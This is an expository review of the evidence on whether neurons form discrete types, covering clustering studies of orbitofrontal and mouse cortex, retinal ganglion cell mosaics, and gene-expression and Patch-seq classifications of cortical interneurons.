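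Hocker, Brody and colleagues found five clusters in the same part of the rat brain in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice* (eLife, 2021). One resembled Hirokawa and colleagues' striatum-projecting neurons, which is some evidence that the category reappears in other animals and another task. But neurons in all five clusters carried information about the rat's choice, whether it received a reward and what had happened on earlier trials, although only one cluster represented reward history just before the choice. The results are better evidence that the groups exist than that each group encodes its own variable.

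Evidence from monkeys also supports distinct groups of neurons. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, grouped neurons once without reference to any variables and once by the variable that best explained each neuron's activity. They measured how well the two groupings matched and concluded that the code was categorical. This is a sensible check because groups created by the choice of variables should not appear when those variables are left out.

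Other studies of the same region did not need to sort neurons into groups. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found separate dimensions for value and choice in the joint activity of monkey neurons. Separate dimensions don't require separate cells. For example, two neurons can carry one variable in the sum of their firing rates and another in the difference. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, re-examined their earlier results from mice without assuming, as they had before, that each neuron encodes one variable. They concluded that the differences they had found between cortical layers did not depend on that assumption. The dispute over categories may therefore not matter much for some questions about circuits.

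Critics of the view that neurons fall into functional categories suspect a sampling problem. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist at Columbia University, argues that single-electrode studies can miss less active neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli. Missing them could exaggerate the share of specialized neurons, but it is harder to see how this would produce the match between wiring and response.

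### A test across the mouse cortex

Studies on the two sides had used different regions, tasks and statistics, so their results were hard to compare. Paninski and colleagues applied one method to many regions in animals doing the same task. They posted the work as a preprint in November 2024, and Nature published it in July 2026.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members run the same experiment in different laboratories. A mouse saw a striped image on one side of a screen and earned water by turning a wheel to bring the image to the centre. The image appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for a block of trials, and then the more likely side switched. The preprint covered 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions.

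The researchers first built a profile for each neuron. They fitted a regression that predicted its activity over one second from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. They added up each variable's effect over time, which gave eight numbers per neuron. They dropped neurons whose activity the model barely helped to predict, and tested only regions with at least 50 neurons left. Their plot of the results shows about 20 of the 43 regions.

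They then used k-means to sort each region's neurons into clusters and calculated a silhouette score. In its standard form, the score for one neuron is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance from the other neurons in its cluster and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A neuron with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6, and one halfway between two clusters scores about zero. The researchers chose the number of clusters that gave the highest average score. They also ignored clusters made up mostly of neurons from a single recording session.

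A high average score alone isn't evidence of groups, because cutting a long, thin cloud of points across the middle produces two halves that are fairly far apart and score higher than the halves of a round cloud. For each region, Posani and colleagues therefore generated many artificial populations from a single bell-shaped cloud that matched the real data in number of neurons, mean, and spread in every direction. They ran the same clustering procedure on these populations and calculated how many standard deviations the real score was above the mean artificial score.

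This comparison was necessary because clusters can look convincing even when there are no real groups. In the primary visual cortex, k-means found five clusters that looked convincing when plotted, but three of them also appeared in an artificial population with no groups. The region passed because its score was higher than those of the artificial populations.

| Population tested | Clearer clusters than the null model? |
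|---|---|
| Single regions (about 20) | Only three: primary visual, primary auditory and the forelimb part of primary touch cortex |
| Touch and movement regions, pooled | Yes, by about 7 standard deviations |
| Medial regions, pooled | Yes, by about 5 |
| Prefrontal regions, pooled | No |
| Lateral regions, pooled | No |
| Whole cortex, pooled | Yes |

The pooled populations did not include the three regions that had passed on their own. Whether neurons form groups therefore depends on scale. Regions differ in what their neurons respond to, so combining them reveals groups, but within most regions the neurons vary without obvious divisions. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear areas of agreement from a distance and a mixture of opinions up close.

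The groups in the visual cortex depended most on the block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, and those in the auditory cortex on reward and whisker movement. "Categorical" here doesn't mean that some cells detect one kind of image and others another. Most parts of the primary touch cortex failed the test, so primary sensory areas are not categorical in general. There is better evidence that clustering grew weaker from sensory regions towards those involved in planning and evaluation, with a correlation of −0.63 between the clustering score and a region's place in that order.

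### Groups and dimensions

Posani and colleagues also worked out how groups limit what a population can represent. If all the neurons in a group respond identically, the group is no more useful to a linear readout than one very reliable neuron, so *k* groups provide at most *k* dimensions. When neurons within groups differ, the limit is higher. For groups with randomly chosen response patterns, they derived

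$$PR_{max} = \frac{Mk(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1+M+k(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

The participation ratio, *PR*, counts dimensions but gives less weight to those with little variation. *M* is the number of conditions, and σ is the spread within groups relative to the spread of their centres. With 16 conditions and three groups of identical neurons, the maximum *PR* is 2.4. If the neurons within each group vary as much as the group centres do (σ = 1), the maximum rises to about 6.6. The formula predicted the values measured in different regions reasonably well.

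They also measured separability. This is the share of the possible splits of the conditions into two equal groups that a linear readout can make. The four conditions in the mouse example have three such splits. A readout of neurons 1 and 2 can make two of them, and adding neuron 3 lets it make all three. In nearly every region, a readout could make more than 90 per cent of the splits with at least 65 per cent accuracy.

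Before measuring separability, the researchers merged any conditions that a readout couldn't tell apart, which left between 5 and 16 depending on the region. A region that encodes little about the task can therefore score as well as one that represents it in detail. Separability also isn't evidence against groups, since the three groups in the mouse example score 100 per cent. Posani and colleagues point out that random nonlinear networks easily produce high-dimensional activity, so the brain may not need a special design for it. Anne Churchland, who helped generate the recordings, told The Transmitter something similar about the lack of groups, saying that a brain is easier to build if axons don't need precise targets.

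### What changed in the published version

The main conclusion survived peer review. The number of neurons rose slightly, to more than 14,000. *The Brain as a Network of Meaning*, an essay about the study, gives the number of recording sessions as about 180, compared with 153 in the preprint. The published title replaces "always high-dimensional" with "highly separable", which is an improvement because the participation ratio was low in some sensory regions while separability was high almost everywhere.

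*Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026), an abstract for a talk a few months before publication, also puts more emphasis on scale. It starts with the categorical structure of the cortex as a whole and then turns to its rarity within regions, the reverse of the preprint's order. The Zuckerman Institute reports that the researchers could identify a neuron's module, or group of related regions, from its responses with surprising accuracy. As with any classifier, this shows only that the modules differ on average, so there may be no gaps between them.

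The preprint's discussion of its limitations calls the mice's task "relatively simple", but the later abstract calls it "a complex task". The preprint's description seems fairer, and the difference matters for how far the conclusion extends.

### Ways the test could miss groups

The mice had practised one task extensively, and a simple task may not need separate groups. Posani and colleagues cite simulations in which artificial networks could solve simple tasks without groups but needed them for complex ones. They list this as the major limitation of their study.

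The choice of variables is also a problem. Every correct response earned water, so the task gave the mice no choice between larger and smaller rewards. A group of neurons dedicated to comparing reward sizes would have had little to respond to, and the researchers might have dropped many of them as unresponsive. Confidence wasn't one of the eight variables either, but this is less serious. Confidence depends partly on contrast and on whether the choice is correct, so confidence cells would appear to respond to similar mixtures of those two variables and would still form a cluster, though one without an obvious name.

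This makes the study a weak test of the findings from rat orbitofrontal cortex, and both sets of results could be right. The rat experiments were designed to separate value and confidence from other variables by varying reward or difficulty. Posani and colleagues' plot of clustering by region includes only one division of the orbitofrontal cortex.

The statistic may also miss small groups because it averages over all the neurons in a region. If 10 out of 300 neurons form a tight group, the average rises by only 0.02 even when k-means isolates them and each scores 0.8 instead of 0.2. More often, k-means will split the large cloud of other neurons and leave the small group inside one of the pieces. The regression also explained on average 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity, and noise in the resulting profiles blurs any gaps between groups.

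The researchers also required each region to score roughly 2.8 standard deviations above the null model, because testing 20 regions at once creates many chances for a false positive. A region at 2.5 would count as having no clusters. Pooling several such regions gives the test more neurons and makes weak groups easier to detect, so some of the structure that appears at larger scales might already exist within regions. Larger samples can't be the whole explanation, since the pooled prefrontal and lateral populations still failed the test. Testing random samples of the pooled neurons, each with as many neurons as a single region, would show how much of the difference comes from sample size.

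The test can also give false positives, because its null model is one particular kind of continuum, a bell-shaped cloud. Neurons spread evenly around a ring would have no gaps between them, but k-means might score them as more clustered than the cloud. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters are not well separated even in the three regions that passed the test. They also note that the cortex contains many genetically distinct types of neuron, which evidently don't produce clear groups of responses in this task.

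The claim that most neurons are generalists goes a little beyond what the clustering result shows. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* points out that a continuum can include cells that respond almost entirely to one variable. Such cells would be specialists without forming a separate type. The recordings may also miss some of them, because highly selective cells, such as the human concept cells, can fire very rarely, and the researchers excluded neurons that fired less than once every two seconds on average.

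### Recording the same neurons in several tasks

A better test would follow the same neurons through several tasks. Two neurons that respond alike in one task may respond differently in the next, while neurons in a real group should continue to respond alike. But adding tasks can also produce false groups. *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* applies this approach to the mouse medial frontal cortex, using three tasks that each had four stages. Between tasks, a neuron could keep its preferred stage or shift it by one, two or three. Comparing the first task with each of the other two gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so even neurons that shifted independently and at random would fall into 16 clusters. The researchers therefore built a null model that kept each neuron's basic tuning and randomised only the shifts.

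Work from MIT in 2026 suggests that testing neurons on several tasks can reveal groups that are not tied to one variable. *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (Life Science Network, 2026) describes prefrontal circuits that the brain can repurpose to store different types of information. *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (Rediff, 2026) reports that clusters of neurons performed the same computation in different tasks, whether they were storing sensory input or a plan for action. A researcher who used only one of those tasks might have identified the same group but mislabeled its members "stimulus cells" or "action cells", because they shared a computation rather than a variable.

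Some of the disagreement may also be about words. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, trace the apparently contradictory findings partly to inconsistent definitions of terms such as "category selectivity" and "mixed selectivity". Stefano Fusi, who helped lead both the 2013 monkey study and the 2026 mouse study, co-wrote the paper. It is easier to compare Hirokawa and colleagues' groups with Posani and colleagues' continuum by asking more narrowly whether neurons cluster more than a specified null model does, in which region, and during which task.

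## Ganglion cell types in the retina

Clustering neurons by their responses works much better in the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, than in most regions of the mouse cortex, where it produced no clear groups. The mouse has roughly 45 types of retinal ganglion cells, which are the retina's output neurons. Many of the same types appear whether researchers sort the cells by light response, shape or gene expression. Researchers can also check the types against the cells' positions, because cells of one type are usually evenly spaced.

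### Why the retina is easy to sample

Photoreceptors detect light and pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells. Amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, modify these signals. The ganglion cells' axons form the optic nerve, which carries all visual information to the brain. Each type of ganglion cell responds to different features of the scene, such as a small dark spot or movement in one direction.

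Most ganglion cell types cover the whole retina, because an animal would lose a type's signal for part of the scene if that type were missing from part of the retina. A small patch should therefore contain nearly all the types. Exceptions include the light-sensitive ganglion cells that *A melanopsin ganglion cell subtype forms a dorsal retinal mosaic* (2023) describes in the upper part of the mouse retina. The retina is also thin and still responds to light after it is removed from the eye, so researchers can stain or trace nearly every ganglion cell in a patch, including quiet cells of the kind that electrodes miss in other parts of the brain.

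### Sorting by response, shape and genes

Baden, Berens and colleagues (2016), in *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse*, sorted cells by their responses to light. They filled the cells with a dye whose brightness follows calcium levels, which rise when a cell is active, and showed the retina a flickering light, moving bars, alternating colours and random checkerboards. Software reduced each cell's responses to 40 numbers and grouped the cells into 72 clusters. The researchers used staining, cell-body size and existing knowledge to rearrange these into 46 groups, 32 of ganglion cells and 14 of amacrine cells from the same layer. They considered 32 a minimum and thought there could be as many as 40 types of ganglion cell.

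The classification by shape comes from *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology* (Bae, Mu and colleagues, 2018), which used electron microscope images of a single patch of retina measuring 0.3 by 0.35 millimetres. Almost 30,000 volunteers in an online project called Eyewire traced the cells. The researchers grouped the cells mainly by the depth at which their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, spread out. They also had recordings of the cells' responses to light, but didn't use them to form the groups.

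Tran, Shekhar and colleagues grouped cells into clusters by gene expression in *Single-cell profiles of retinal ganglion cells differing in resilience to injury* (2019). About three hours passed between removing an eye and capturing the cells' RNA, so some clusters might have reflected changes after death. The researchers repeated the experiment with a drug that blocks new gene activity and found the same types in the same proportions. The proportions also closely matched those in stained, intact retinas. Rheaume, Jereen and colleagues found slightly fewer types in a smaller study, *Single cell transcriptome profiling of retinal ganglion cells identifies cellular subtypes* (2018).

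In *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022) recorded from one cell at a time, then measured the shape or gene expression of some of those cells.

| What the researchers sorted by | Ganglion cells | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Light responses, 2016 | 5,024 | 32 |
| Shape, 2018 | 381 | 47 |
| Gene expression, 2018 | 6,225 | 40 |
| Gene expression, 2019 | 35,699 | 45, later 46 |
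| Light responses, with shape or genes for some cells, 2022 | 1,859 | 42 |

### The mosaic test

None of these studies used the arrangement of cells across the retina to form its groups, so the arrangement can serve as an independent check. Cells of the same type are spaced apart from one another, but mostly not from cells of other types. *Avian Cone Photoreceptors Tile the Retina as Five Independent, Self-Organizing Mosaics* (2010) shows this in cones, the colour-sensitive photoreceptors, of birds. Each cone was surrounded by a zone, clearly wider than a cell, that contained few others of its own type, though cones of other types could sit right beside it. Each type therefore forms its own evenly spaced pattern, or mosaic, and the mosaics overlap independently.

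To run the test, a researcher sorts the cells by a property such as gene expression, maps the cells in one group, and calculates the group's regularity index and coverage factor. The regularity index is the average distance between neighbours divided by the standard deviation of those distances (*The patterning of retinal horizontal cells*, 2014). The coverage factor is the average number of cells whose dendrites reach any given point.

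Suppose a strip of retina is 600 micrometres long and contains two types of ganglion cell, A and B, with six cells of each type. Each cell's dendrites span 200 micrometres. If we ignore the ends of the strip, the coverage factor for type A is 6 × 200 / 600 = 2.

| Group | Positions (micrometres) | Distances between neighbours | Regularity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 140, 260, 350, 440, 560 | 90, 120, 90, 90, 120 | 6.9 | 2 |
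| B | 60, 170, 270, 390, 480, 590 | 110, 100, 120, 90, 110 | 10.4 | 2 |
| A and B merged | all twelve | 10, 80, 30, 90, 10, 80, 40, 50, 40, 80, 30 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Half of A | 50, 140, 440 | 90, 300 | 1.9 | 1 |

Merging the two types by mistake puts some cells almost on top of each other, so the regularity index drops sharply and the coverage doubles. Splitting type A in half by mistake also lowers the regularity, but it halves the coverage, and no dendrites from one of the halves reach the stretch between 240 and 340 micrometres.

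Dendrites of ganglion cells of the same type overlap more than in the traditional account, where each type covers the retina once, like tiles on a floor. The median coverage factor in Bae and colleagues' clusters was between 2 and 3, meaning that two or three cells of a type typically covered a given point. They noticed that places where five cells overlapped did not contain five times as much dendrite as places with one, because dendrites are sparser in some parts of a cell's territory than in others. They proposed that the total density of a type's dendrites stays even across the retina.

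To test this, they divided the patch into a grid and measured how much the density varied from box to box. For comparison, they moved and rotated each cluster's cells at random 10,000 times. A cluster passed if fewer than 1 per cent of the random arrangements were as even as the real one. Of the 47 clusters, 24 passed. By chance alone, about one cluster would pass in every two such experiments. Some well-established types narrowly failed, including one with only four cells in the patch, probably because the sample was too small.

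Even density alone doesn't show that a cluster is a single type. If one type has a density of 3 everywhere and another has a density of 5 everywhere, a cluster that merges them has an even density of 8. Bae and colleagues therefore also required a normal coverage factor, roughly 1.5 to 3.5. They considered 33 clusters confirmed, including types that other researchers had already established. Another cluster appeared to combine two known types.

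Coverage also showed that some light-response groups combined several cell types. One of Baden and colleagues' groups had a coverage factor of 7.7, while the average was 2.0. Its cells respond to movement, and earlier work had found four types of such cells, each responding most to movement in a different direction. Dividing 7.7 by four gives 1.9, close to the average, as expected if the software had merged the four types.

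I think the mosaic test is stronger than most agreement between measurements, because interactions between neighbouring cells produce the spacing.

 The difference between types therefore matters to the developing tissue, and isn't only a pattern that software found in the measurements.

Regular spacing supports a proposed type, but its absence doesn't refute one. The AII amacrine cell is a well-known type with an established role in night vision, yet *The mosaic of AII amacrine cell bodies in rat retina* (2022) reports that the positions of its cell bodies can't be distinguished from random ones. Spacing is also harder to test for a type defined by gene expression, because sequencing normally requires separating the cells, which loses their positions. Researchers then have to find the type's marker genes in intact tissue before they can measure its spacing.

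### Why matching totals are not enough

Most of the totals for the mouse lie between 40 and 47, but as with the cerebellum's basket and stellate cells, equal totals don't mean that the groups contain the same cells. Suppose one method sorts six cells into the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, and another sorts them into 1–3, 2–5 and 4–6. Both find three types, but they have no pair in common. The totals also aren't fully independent, because researchers who expect about 40 types may be less inclined to question a result near that number.

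A better test is to measure several properties in the same cell. Goetz and colleagues placed an electrode against each ganglion cell and flashed spots of 12 sizes at the centre of its receptive field. They assigned the cells to 42 types by hand, using moving bars and gratings to separate some types. They then obtained usable images of 136 cells and gene readings from 103, and matched these to the earlier classifications based on shape and gene expression.

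Many of the matches were good. In 30 of the 32 response types with at least two imaged cells, cells of the same type were more alike in shape than the average pair in the data. That is a weak test, but ten types were more than ten times as compact as the average. Many response types also matched a single gene-expression cluster.

The large "alpha" ganglion cells are a particularly clear case. *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina* (Krieger, Qiao and colleagues, 2017) described three known types and a new one by their responses, structure and molecular markers. The classifications by shape and by gene expression each contain four clusters that match these types. Baden and colleagues also found smaller cells that responded much like two of the alpha types. A stain they had not used for sorting marked the alpha cells but not the smaller ones, and the two kinds formed separate mosaics.

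Recording cells' responses and then sequencing the same cells can also correct a plausible guess. Based on the shape and gene expression of the cells in one cluster, Tran and colleagues suggested that the cluster might be a missing type that responds to both brightening and darkening, and most strongly to one direction of movement. When Goetz and colleagues sequenced cells whose responses they had recorded, the cells that matched this cluster responded to brightening and belonged to three types, each responding most strongly to a different direction.

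### Where the classifications disagree

In that case, recordings separated cells that gene expression had grouped together. Tran and colleagues added their 46th type in a similar way. Their software had put cells that respond most to upward movement in the same cluster as cells that respond most to downward movement. They split the cluster because they already knew of the two types. Two genes were active in largely different cells within the cluster, and a mouse line that labels only one of the types confirmed the split.

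Recordings can also miss a type that is obvious from its shape. Type 25 in the Eyewire data makes up 5.8 per cent of ganglion cells and has a convincing mosaic. Goetz and colleagues recorded 1,859 cells, and a random sample of that size should contain about 108 of type 25, but they couldn't identify any. These cells probably respond poorly to flashed spots, since their responses in the Eyewire recordings were also weak. In a small patch where Goetz and colleagues tried to record every cell, they identified 42 of 54 probable ganglion cells. The other 12 didn't fire, although the procedure may have damaged some of them.

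Assigning new cells to the listed types is error-prone. Goetz and colleagues trained a classifier on responses to spots, after merging types that differed only in their preferred direction or orientation. It identified the correct type, out of 34, for 59 per cent of new cells, compared with 3 per cent by chance. It misclassified every new cell from nine of the types, and the researchers attribute its errors mainly to a lack of training examples. *Nitric oxide modulates contrast suppression* (2025) uses another classifier to assign cells from new retinas to Baden and colleagues' groups, and discards cells with low confidence scores. This is useful for comparing experiments, but it can't discover a type missing from the original list.

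Goetz and colleagues also found, to their disappointment, that types with similar responses were often not similar in shape or gene expression. The matches could still be right, and this result may even strengthen the case for separate types. If all three retinal classifications reflected one continuous variable, as may be the case for simple and complex cells, types that were close by one measurement should also be close by the others. However, the comparison reduced each kind of data to two dimensions, so it could have missed some similarities.

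### Newer data and other species

Responses also depend on conditions. In *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, Jouty, Hilgen and colleagues (2018) found substantial differences between retinas, which is a problem for studies that pool cells from many animals. Responses can even change within one retina during an experiment. In *Eyewire II*, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) recorded from five neighbouring fields in turn, and one well-known type of amacrine cell responded differently from field to field, probably because its cells had adapted to different amounts of light. Clustering the pooled responses could split such a type in two. Mapping the cells' positions would reveal the mistake, because each supposed type would be missing from some of the fields.

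Eyewire II covers nearly one square millimetre of mouse retina, about ten times the area of the largest earlier reconstructions. Its researchers have corrected the tracing of more than 4,000 ganglion cells, but haven't finished sorting them into types. They sorted bipolar cells first, using expert labels and axon shapes, and recovered all 15 known types. These types accounted for 95 per cent of the candidate cells, and their mosaics had very few breaks. Because experts supplied labels for known types, finding those types again is weaker evidence than the regular spacing of their cells. The researchers plan to use mosaics to check the ganglion cell types too. With several times more cells per type, fewer real types should fail the check just because the sample is small.

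Comparisons between species test whether the types reappear in animals that evolved separately. *Altered proportions of retinal cell types and distinct visual codes in rodents* (2025) compared gene expression in the laboratory mouse and *Rhabdomys*, another rodent. It found 33 clusters of ganglion cells in *Rhabdomys*, and nearly all the clusters across its retina matched specific mouse types. The proportions of the types can differ greatly between species. In the mouse, the most common type defined by gene expression makes up only 8.4 per cent of ganglion cells. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022) reports that five types make up about 80 per cent of ganglion cells in the primate retina, and 19 types make up about 97 per cent.

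*Connectome of a human foveal retina* (2025) extends this work to the fovea, the part of the human retina with the sharpest vision. The researchers used both shape and orderly spacing to define many of the cell types, so the spacing can't serve as an independent check on those types.

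## Cortical cell types defined by gene expression

When researchers sort the retina's ganglion cells by shape, many of the groups match those defined by gene expression. In the cortex, experts often disagreed about how to classify the same cells by shape. Gene sequencing let researchers classify cells without relying on those judgments, and it has produced a small number of broad families that other measurements support. Within these families, the number of types depends on how many cells researchers sequence and where they set their thresholds, and many of the types blend into one another.

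### What the experts agreed on

The argument was mainly about interneurons, whose axons stay within the cortex. Most of them inhibit other cells by releasing the chemical GABA. Since Cajal, anatomists have given them names such as basket cell and double bouquet cell, often using one name for several shapes.

In *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons* (2013), DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues measured how much experts disagree when they classify interneurons. They showed 42 experts images of the same 320 interneurons, from six species including mice, cats and humans. For each cell, the experts chose one of nine type names or "other". They also answered simpler questions, such as whether the axon stayed in one layer and whether the image was clear enough to classify the cell.

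Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the rest. If two experts each called 90 per cent of the images clear enough, choosing at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of them. The researchers therefore used measures of the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two experts agreed on 85 per cent of the images, their score would be only 0.17. This happened in the study, where the question about clear images had the highest raw agreement of all and the lowest corrected score.

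For the type names, even the raw agreement was below 50 per cent, but it varied a lot between names:

| Agreement after correcting for chance | Type names |
|---|---|
| Highest | Chandelier |
| High or medium | Martinotti, horse-tail, neurogliaform |
| Low | Large basket, common basket, common type, Cajal–Retzius, arcade, other |

Chandelier and Martinotti cells are easy to recognise. A chandelier cell's axon ends in short vertical rows that look like candlesticks, and a Martinotti cell's axon climbs towards the surface of the cortex. When DeFelipe and colleagues merged either type with another, corrected agreement among the experts fell. It rose when they merged "common type", "common basket" and "large basket" with each other, which suggests that the experts had no shared way of telling those three apart.

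Some of the disagreement must come from the images. The experts had no information about the cells' genes or electrical behaviour, and Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues (2019), in *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists*, later found that ten cells had been upside down. But DeFelipe and colleagues also found experts giving a cell a different name from the one they themselves had published for it. Experts were more consistent in Mihaljević and colleagues' check, where four of them matched their earlier labels for 91 of 104 cells. However, the check counted arcade, common basket and large basket cells as one type, so it did not test the distinctions that had caused much of the disagreement.

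DeFelipe and colleagues had wanted only what the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson called a gardener's classification, which sorts plants by what they are good for rather than by how they are related, as a botanist's does. They concluded that even this was untenable for the time being. Seven years later, DeFelipe joined Yuste, Hawrylycz and many others in proposing to classify cortical cells by gene expression instead, in *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (2020).

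### From gene counts to a list of types

Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, describe in detail how their software turns gene readings into types. They sequenced 23,822 cells from two areas of the mouse cortex, the primary visual cortex and a frontal area involved in planning movements. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Count the RNA fragments that match each gene. A typical cell had fragments from about 9,500 genes.
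2. Keep the genes that vary more than expected between cells, and compress them into at most 20 dimensions. Drop any dimension that mostly tracks the quality of the sample.
3. Split the cells into groups, deliberately starting with too many.
4. Merge any group that has fewer than four cells or differs too little from its nearest neighbours.
5. Repeat the process inside each group until no further split survives.
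6. Run everything 100 times on random samples of 80 per cent of the cells, and form the final groups from cells that usually end up together.

The merging rule largely determines how many types there are. For each pair of neighbouring groups, the software finds the genes that differ clearly between them. Such a gene must differ at least twofold, and must be active in more than half the cells of one group and far fewer of the other. It then adds up

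$$\text{score} = \sum_g \min(20,\; -\log_{10} p_g)$$

where $p_g$ is the p-value for gene *g*, corrected for the number of genes tested. The groups stay separate if the score is above 150. Eight genes with overwhelming evidence are enough, since they contribute 20 each, and so are 51 genes with p-values of 0.001.

The threshold of 150 has no special biological meaning. When Tasic and colleagues reclustered one family of inhibitory cells with thresholds of 80 and 300, they found more types at 80 and fewer at 300. A low threshold can also cause temporary cell states to be counted as types. Some of the 133 types had unusually high or low activity in genes that respond when a mouse sees light after a period in the dark, and the researchers think these types are probably cell states.

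The score also depends on the number of cells, because a p-value shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose 20 genes differ between two groups and each contributes 5, for a total of 100, so the software merges the groups. With twice as many cells and the same differences, each gene would contribute about 10, the total would be about 200, and the groups would count as two types. A larger sample of the same brain can therefore produce a longer list of types, much as a larger dictionary can split a sparse autoencoder's latents.

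Tasic and colleagues repeated the analysis on subsets of their cells to check how much the list of cell types depended on sample size. Most types remained distinct from similar types even with far fewer cells, so sample size alone doesn't explain the list.

It is harder to tell whether gaps separate the types. A cut through a continuum could reappear in all 100 reruns, and its two halves could have low p-values, because the software calculates the p-values from the same cells and genes it used to make the cut. The procedure never compares the result with a continuous null model like the one Posani and colleagues used for responses.

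The study measures how blurred the boundaries between cell types are. After clustering, a classifier repeatedly assigned each cell to the type whose average it most resembled. It assigned 21,195 cells to the same type more than 90 times out of 100. The other 2,627, about 11 per cent, were intermediate, and nearly all of them fell between two types.

### More cells, more types, and sometimes fewer

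The same group's earlier study covered only the visual cortex and found 49 types. The 2018 study found 133, of which 111 occurred in the visual cortex. Some of the increase came from cells that the earlier study had hardly sampled, including a family of excitatory neurons in the deeper layers.

More data also removed some types. Three earlier types in layer 4 became a single group of 1,404 cells that varied continuously. Cells at opposite ends of this group differed about as much as the group differed from one of its neighbours, although there were fewer intermediate cells between the group and that neighbour. This continuous variation had appeared as separate clusters in the earlier study, which had fewer cells and less sensitive sequencing.

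A gap between cell types can also result from which areas researchers sampled. Nearly all the excitatory types in the 2018 study belonged to only one of the two areas, and even the best-matched pairs typically differed in 78 genes, while inhibitory cells of one type typically differed in only two genes between the areas. But the two areas are at opposite ends of the cortex. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* cites later work that sampled the areas in between and found a gradual transition. The cells at the two ends do differ, but the gap between them appeared because the 2018 study sampled only the ends.

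In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to the whole mouse brain. They sequenced about seven million cells and discarded about three million, because damaged cells and mixtures of debris can look like new types or like transitions between types. They grouped the remaining four million or so into four levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters.

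To test the levels, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on four fifths of the cells and used it to classify the rest. Its median accuracy was 98 per cent for subclasses and 87 per cent for clusters. The cluster result is impressive with so many clusters to choose from, but the lower accuracy shows that this finest level is the least certain. Yao and colleagues accept that some clusters may not be true types.

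They also had evidence from a method that detects RNA in brain slices, where the cells are still in place. Every subclass had its own characteristic location. The clustering software hadn't used location, so this is good evidence for the subclasses. The evidence is not completely independent, because the researchers also considered location when they adjusted the final hierarchy by hand.

Time of day had a limited effect on how the cells were classified. About 1.1 million of the sequenced cells came from mice in the dark phase of their daily cycle. The expression of clock genes differed between the light and dark phases across much of the brain, but every subclass except one contained cells from both phases.

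### Testing the types with Patch-seq

Patch-seq measures gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour in the same neuron. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a neuron in a slice of living brain, injects pulses of current and records the voltage. Meanwhile, a tracer called biocytin spreads from the pipette into the cell's branches. The researcher then sucks out much of the cell's contents for sequencing and later stains the slice to reveal the cell's shape.

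In *Integrated morphoelectric and transcriptomic classification of cortical GABAergic cells* (2020), Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues used Patch-seq to study inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex. They identified 28 "met-types", groups with consistent shape, electrical behaviour and gene expression, according to the review *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification*. Using genes alone, Tasic and colleagues had found 61 inhibitory types, nearly all of them present in both cortical areas they sampled. Requiring the three kinds of measurement to agree thus gives a much shorter list. The review adds that gene-defined types vary continuously to some degree and don't match shapes or electrical properties one to one.

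*Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) also included excitatory neurons. The team sequenced 1,329 cells and reconstructed the shapes of 646 of them. They kept the 1,227 sequenced cells that they could match to known gene-expression types. The cells covered 77 of the 90 neuronal types that a parallel study had defined in the same area.

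The main inhibitory families are named after marker genes: *Pvalb*, *Sst*, *Vip* and *Lamp5*. The broad families, both inhibitory and excitatory, matched the cells' electrical properties well. *Pvalb* cells, for example, fire very fast. Scala and colleagues predicted each cell's family from the ten cells with the most similar electrical properties, and the predictions were mostly right. The main exception was a pair of excitatory families that overlapped heavily. Adding the cells' shapes to the electrical data separated the families better.

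The finer types within a family usually had no clear borders. Among *Vip* cells, how quickly the voltage responded to current changed gradually from one type to the next. *Pvalb* basket cells ranged from small and shrub-like to wide or tall, with intermediate shapes. The experts in 2013 may have failed to agree about basket cells partly because they had to draw a border where there may not be one. Chandelier cells, which the experts agreed on most, were also distinct in gene expression, and one chandelier type was among the most uniform in electrical behaviour.

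Scala and colleagues also compared 200 pairs of types within families and found that types with similar gene expression tended to have similar electrical properties, with a correlation of 0.60. This alone is weak evidence of a continuum, because separate categories can also be similar in both ways, as lions and tigers are in their genes and bodies.

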